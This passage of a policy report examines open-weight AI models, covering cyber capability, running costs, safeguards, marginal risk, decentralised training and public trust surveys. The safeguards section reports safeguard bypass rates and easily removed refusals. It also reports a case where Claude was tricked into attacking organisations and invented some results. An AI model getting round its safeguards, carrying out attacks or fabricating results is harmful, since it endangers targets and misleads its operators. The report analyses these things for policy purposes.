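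In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if people fear a free competitor. But their finding counts against Anthropic's own forecast in April that comparable models would take 6 to 12 months to appear.

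Nobody has a comparable figure for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI graded the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would have counted as compliance. GLM-5.2's strong score on graduate science questions doesn't settle the comparison either, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from fixing a failed experiment. A model could match others on the first task and be far behind on the second.

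### What it takes to run one

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the size of each. At 8 bits each, a billion parameters take up one gigabyte. Compressing them to 4 bits each halves the memory needed but usually makes the model somewhat worse. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H200 chips for the 8-bit version |
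|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | about 700 billion | 700 GB | 350 GB | 5 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 20 |

The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for each conversation, so in practice GLM-5.3 would need a standard server with eight chips. Solaiman and colleagues' figures for an older Nvidia chip imply a price of about $25,000 each, so the server would cost at least $200,000. Kimi K3 would need three such servers.

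An organisation that rented the eight chips instead, at $3 an hour each, would pay $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year if it never switched them off. For an organisation with 500 employees, that comes to about $420 per employee. A university, hospital group or town council could afford this, though it would also need someone who can keep the server running.

Individuals have to use smaller models. The small Gemma model, for example, fits on a good gaming graphics card at 4-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models from a year or less earlier.

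Most people who use a large open-weight model will therefore rent it from a hosting company and pay by the token, or fragment of text. At advertised prices, AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the daily volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

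### Who has gained so far

The Fable 5 suspension was an unplanned test of whether people could keep working with open-weight models when a hosted one became unavailable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese rivals. Nobody has published how many customers switched or how many went back in July.

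When OpenAI's agents, running on closed models, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company makes its money from sharing open models, argues that the systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that criminals can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

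Open weights also benefit researchers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the test, delay it or supply a specially prepared version. British testers could not do this when Anthropic left them out of its Mythos 5.1 launch. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also requires access to the weights.

Cloutier and colleagues describe open-weight models as capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic's fortune, and report worries that cheap substitutes will reduce closed companies' profits. This competition benefits customers through lower prices, but its effect on safety depends on what the closed companies would cut first.

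### Safeguards and marginal risk

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work and let selected security partners use the model first. According to Baptista and Chen, the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source programmers, not only to the partners of a few closed companies.

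The only safeguards left in a private copy of an open-weight model are its trained refusals, which AISI notes people can often remove easily. Many users would not need to remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

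None of this yet measures harm. The useful comparison is between what people can do with the new model and what they could already do without it, a difference researchers call marginal risk. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious break-ins a year with existing tools. A new open-weight model would raise that to 130, but it also helps defenders prevent 20, which leaves 110. The model's marginal harm is 10 break-ins a year, although criminals may well have used it in all 110.

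Supporters of open release like this test because it stops people from blaming a model for things a search engine already made possible. But the test can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each release makes attacks 5 per cent more common than they were after the previous one, every release looks harmless, but attacks rise by 63 per cent after ten releases. A fairer test would also compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

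*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the best evidence on cost. It showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that a browser maker had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The marginal harm is the difference between such an attack and what $1,000 would have bought before August from an older model or a hired expert. It is probably large for a criminal without skills and small for a foreign intelligence agency, which already has experts.

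The best-documented misuse so far involved a hosted model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, broke into a small number of targets, and invented some results that its operators then had to check. Hosted access therefore does not prevent serious misuse, but this case is known because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the attack might never have been reported, so the scarcity of reports about open-weight misuse is weak evidence that it is rare.

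According to AISI's figures, defenders' head start shrank by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026. The Next Web reports that the White House's review framework does not yet cover open-weight models, so developers decide whether to publish them.

### Training across many sites

The discussion so far concerns who can use a finished model, but someone must first train it, usually in one very large data centre. If volunteers around the world could train a model together, no company or government could stop them from producing the next one.

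The obstacle to decentralised training is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the text and calculates how to adjust the weights, and then all the groups average their adjustments before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one exchange is 20 gigabytes. Special cables in a data centre carry that in under a second. A good home connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds, and the exchange is repeated at each of many thousands of steps.

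In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before sharing the total change. Spreading the 160 seconds over 500 steps adds about a third of a second to each. In the researchers' experiments, training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which limits how long each can train before the next one. Later projects also compress the data they send.

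The start-up Prime Intellect used the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text with contributors on three continents. In early 2026 a project called Covenant-72B went further, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed at six operations per parameter per token, which allows a comparison with Epoch AI's estimates for models trained in the usual way:

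| Model | Where it was trained | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Many sites | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Many sites | 5 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | One company | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | One company | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch marks the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but only a very large error would change the comparison much. Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of the computing used for a leading open-weight model from January 2026, and about a thousandth of that used for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The eightfold growth in computing from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in less than a year and a half is impressive, but closed companies were also increasing theirs.

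The word "volunteers" also makes these projects sound more open than they are. Basic DiLoCo requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra data needed for training, so the contributors to INTELLECT-1 supplied servers full of data-centre chips, and people with laptops could not take part.

Covenant-72B is the best case for using blockchain in decentralised training, because it was trained on the cryptocurrency network Bittensor. When strangers help to train a model, somebody has to pay them and catch those who submit useless work. Bittensor scored each contribution and paid for it in its own currency, and the strangers produced a usable model without a company vetting them. The model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released for free in July 2023. Llama 2 70B scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026.

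On this evidence, blockchain projects were nearly three years behind the open-weight models that anyone could already download for free. The price of a project's currency doesn't measure whether the project is catching up. A shared ledger also doesn't increase the supply of chips. If a few people own most of the currency, they may control the rewards and, through them, the training.

The communication trick may help large companies more than volunteers. A company can use it to spread one training run across several of its own data centres while remaining the run's only owner. Belfield acknowledged that this could weaken controls on huge data centres.

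### Who can stop the supply

People who run open-weight models themselves therefore still depend on a small number of developers. Four Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and any of them can stop publishing. Nobody can take back the files already released, but they soon become outdated because the best models are improving so quickly.

Other companies have already stopped publishing model weights or cut back. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as hosted only. The French company Mistral published the weights of its early models but withheld those of Mistral Large in 2024, as Chatham House recorded at the time. Alibaba still publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as hosted only.

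Z.ai may come under similar pressure. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and that its market value was $65 billion in July 2026, about 600 times as much. Shareholders will want much larger revenues, and the obvious way to raise them is to charge for the best model. Beijing, for its own reasons, could also order the company to stop releasing model weights. The maker of an open-weight model and its government can restrict access for profit or political reasons only until the weights are released.

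Amazon's Ergo gives people outside China a fallback, though it lags another three months behind on Raschka's measure. But a fallback that depends on one American company is not very secure, and the US government can put pressure on Amazon far more easily than on Moonshot.

The US government does have some leverage over Moonshot through its controls on chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to build and run frontier AI. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

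The effects may already be visible. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between Chinese and Western models, now three to six months, could grow to about nine, with tighter defences against copying from hosted models adding to the delay. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases if it loses rented chips entirely. The nine-month gap and Moonshot's timeline are forecasts, and both Z.ai and Moonshot have an interest in the outcome of the rule. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by China's Huawei, which would reduce Washington's leverage if they prove good enough.

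An American rule meant to slow Chinese AI may also slow the supply of open-weight models to users the rule does not mention, such as a hospital in Brazil that has nobody in Washington to complain to.

### National models

Some governments want to make their own models instead. The June cut-off strengthened the case, and Europe and Britain both have plans. RUSI describes a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that intends to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Some national and regional projects predate the cut-off. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, and South-East Asia already had a model family called SEA-LION.

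Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could match the frontier today for $1 billion would need $8 billion to $43 billion to do so in three years. They conclude that few states can keep up, and that the rest should aim instead to control how they run models, through negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a hedge.

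A national model can also be built on a foreign one. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen. This is sensible, because Singapore gets a model that works in the region's languages for a small part of the cost of training one from scratch, and Alibaba cannot switch it off. But Singapore will want a newer Qwen in a year or two, and Alibaba will decide whether to release one for download.

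## Surveys: whom the public trusts with AI

Governments that pay for a national model assume that their citizens would rather depend on them than on a foreign company. That assumption seems fairly safe in Singapore. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports that adults surveyed online there trusted the national government, local universities and the military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations.

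Few Americans trust either AI companies or government to make decisions about AI. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to "make decisions about how AI is developed and used", compared with 19 per cent for state and local governments, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic paid for the survey, but it is unlikely to have invented a result that ranks its own industry last. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracted distrust from trust and found positive scores only for respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5).

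Experts also do well in *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that began in November 2024. In advanced economies, at least 78 per cent of respondents had moderate or high confidence in universities and in health organisations "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", compared with 64 per cent for big technology companies and 58 per cent for governments. However, universities don't control access to frontier models, and they might lose some of this goodwill if they did.

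### How the question changes the answer

Melbourne and KPMG found more confidence in technology companies than in governments, while Anthropic found slightly less trust in AI companies than in the federal government. The surveys asked about different tasks, and someone may think Google would build a better model than a ministry would but still not want Google to decide who can use it. The Melbourne figures also look high because they include "moderate" confidence. Only 30 per cent of respondents had high confidence in technology companies, and 26 per cent in their government.

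Americans gave quite different answers to similar questions in two polls from the same few weeks of 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively". In an Ipsos poll reported in the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

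The two polls are not enough to show that Americans doubt their government's motives more than its ability. The same comparison gives 70 and 49 per cent for Germany, but 33 and 61 per cent for Argentina. Comparisons within a single poll are safer, because the two pollsters found their respondents in different ways and offered them different answers to choose from, which probably matters as much as the one-adverb difference between their questions.

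Questions about businesses in general mostly concern companies that use AI but don't make it. Gallup (2025) found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "to use artificial intelligence responsibly", up from 21 per cent in 2023. The share fell to 27 per cent in 2026, according to Semafor. The last row of the table comes from another Pew survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

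| US results | When, and how many people | Task | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | March 2025, 3,605 | Regulate AI effectively | 44% trust | Not asked |
| Stanford HAI (Ipsos poll) | March–April 2025, 23,216 in 30 countries | Regulate AI responsibly | 31% trust | Not asked |
| Gallup | May 2025, 3,007 | Use AI responsibly | Not asked | 31% trust businesses |
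| Anthropic | November–December 2025, 51,993 | Make decisions about AI | 20% trust | 15% trust |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 | Government: regulate effectively. Companies: develop and use responsibly | 67% lack confidence | 59% lack confidence |

### Distrusting a government and wanting it to act

In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least 51 per cent therefore wanted government involvement but did not trust the federal government to make those decisions.

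Other American polls also find that people doubt the government's handling of AI but want it to play a role. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. Yet in an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, nearly two-thirds said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67 per cent of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

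These answers are consistent. People who think the police are incompetent usually still want burglary to be illegal. It is also easier for officials to make companies publish test results, or pay for the harm they cause, than to decide who may use a model. In Anthropic's survey, the most popular ideas for making AI benefit humanity were of this easier kind. Forty-seven per cent put legal liability among their top three, and 44 per cent chose putting safety ahead of growth.

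People also seem willing to accept slower progress in exchange for rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster this, however, and support is weaker when they can easily say they are unsure. In a 50-state survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41 per cent feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27 per cent feared that it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure.

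### Two polls about Anthropic and the government

Two American polls taken four months apart seem to disagree about who should win when Anthropic and the government fall out.

Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology think tank, on 25 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 53 per cent would let companies restrict how their technology is used, while 29 per cent would make companies give the military full access.

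The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June, while Fable 5 was suspended and the public had no access to it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 49 per cent thought the government should have the final say over AI safety in a dispute, while 15 per cent chose the companies. When asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30 per cent said the government, 14 per cent said Anthropic and 56 per cent picked neither.

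Most people may have sided with caution in both February and June, which is a simpler explanation than a change of mind. In February the company wanted to limit the technology while the government wanted to use it more freely, and in June the government wanted limits. Consistent with this explanation, Verasight also found that 81 per cent would let the government block the release of a risky system.

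The wording may also have contributed to the difference. ITIF's question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than half of the people in that poll were "very concerned" about each. Verasight's question was about "safety" in general, which sounds like a regulator's job. A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking a random half of respondents about a cautious company and an eager government, and the other half about the reverse, in otherwise identical words.

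If people do back whichever side is more careful, neither government nor companies can claim a general mandate from these polls. The June result would not justify the Pentagon removing a supplier's limits, and the February result would not justify Anthropic releasing a model that officials thought dangerous.

### Party loyalty

Trust in the American government depends a good deal on who is running it. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Gottfried and colleagues found that the figure had fallen to 61 per cent for Republicans and risen to 74 per cent for Democrats. The national total moved only from 62 to 67 per cent because the two shifts partly offset each other.

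This also happens outside the United States. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries they surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI.

Party differences are much smaller on whether the government should have power over AI. In Verasight's poll, 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans would let it block a risky release, and 53 and 52 per cent, respectively, would give it the final say. Public support for a regulator might therefore hold up better after an election than confidence in the people who run it. An agency with some independence from the White House would fit these opinions best.

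Opinions about companies have also split by party. In 2024 about 60 per cent of each party lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the share was 65 per cent among Democrats and 53 per cent among Republicans. Some Democrats may have come to associate the companies with Trump, but Pew did not test this.

The clearest evidence that party cues affect opinion comes from a poll question on public ownership. Verasight asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and named Sanders only to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. If the two groups were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, given the poll's margin of error. Among Republicans the drop was larger, from 59 to 48 per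 cent.

A year earlier, when government stakes in companies were Trump's idea, 83 per cent of Republicans supported them and 51 per cent of Democrats opposed them, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2025). Those stakes were not specifically in AI companies, and the deals worked differently from Sanders's compulsory transfer. Still, each party was keener on public shareholding when the idea came from its own side.

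Support for a public fund is also not the same as support for nationalising the models, because people may mostly want the money. In a July poll of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 40 per cent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, making it the most popular of seven policies.

The Sanders experiment varied the sponsor of a policy but not the owner of the models. None of these polls randomly varied whether a company, a government or a university controlled the same AI system and measured how many people would accept its use. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the distrust is about ownership and how much is about AI.

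### High-trust and low-trust countries

Pew's 2025 survey covered 28,333 people in 24 countries besides the United States. The median share who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively was 55 per cent, but the share varied widely between countries.

| Share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
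| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

Indians and Germans might accept a national steward fairly readily. Greeks would be more likely to accept one run by the EU, though most don't trust the EU either. Nigerians trust the US and China far more than their own government, so public trust is a weak argument for a national model there.

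When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in 2026, it was deciding for people who cannot vote in American elections. In Germany, only a third of people trusted the US government to regulate AI, and the median across all 25 countries was 37 per cent.

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 76 per cent of people wanted international laws on AI, but the Singaporean and American surveys show little trust in the international bodies that would have to apply them. The Melbourne and KPMG study also found that 71 per cent supported joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators. In the United States, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that most of 2,051 adults wanted companies and government to manage AI together.

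High trust in a government does not show that the government deserves it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that between 65 and 90 per cent of people had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI in a group of countries that included Norway, Saudi Arabia and China. Unlike Norwegians, people in Saudi Arabia and China cannot vote their government out, and some may hesitate to criticise it in a survey.

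### Legitimacy and what people know

Surveys can help measure legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that someone has the right to decide even when the decision goes against them. Legitimacy is one reason to give a steward authority. People are more likely to obey a rule, and less likely to vote for someone who promises to scrap it, if they think the right body made it.

Polls are only a rough guide to legitimacy, because public trust does not give a company the legal right to regulate or take that right away from an elected government. Polls also don't measure competence. In June, twice as many Americans trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic, yet the public evidence, most of it from Anthropic, suggests that the company had judged the flaw in Fable 5 better than the government had.

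Critics of polling can also argue that respondents don't know what they are choosing between. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute, and 30 per cent had no opinion on labelling a company a supply-chain risk. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83 per cent knew of no law or policy on AI in their country. The figure was 95 per cent in the Czech Republic, although the EU had passed its AI Act several months earlier.

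This is a good reason to give little weight to majority support for any particular measure, such as a 50 per cent stock transfer, but it is not a reason to let companies decide. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, yet they leave the job to officials whom a legislature can question, not to the commercial banks, which understand it well. An AI company's engineers know more than the public about what a model can do, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should have to bear.

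Familiarity with AI does not seem to weaken the demand for government involvement. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 per cent of all respondents.
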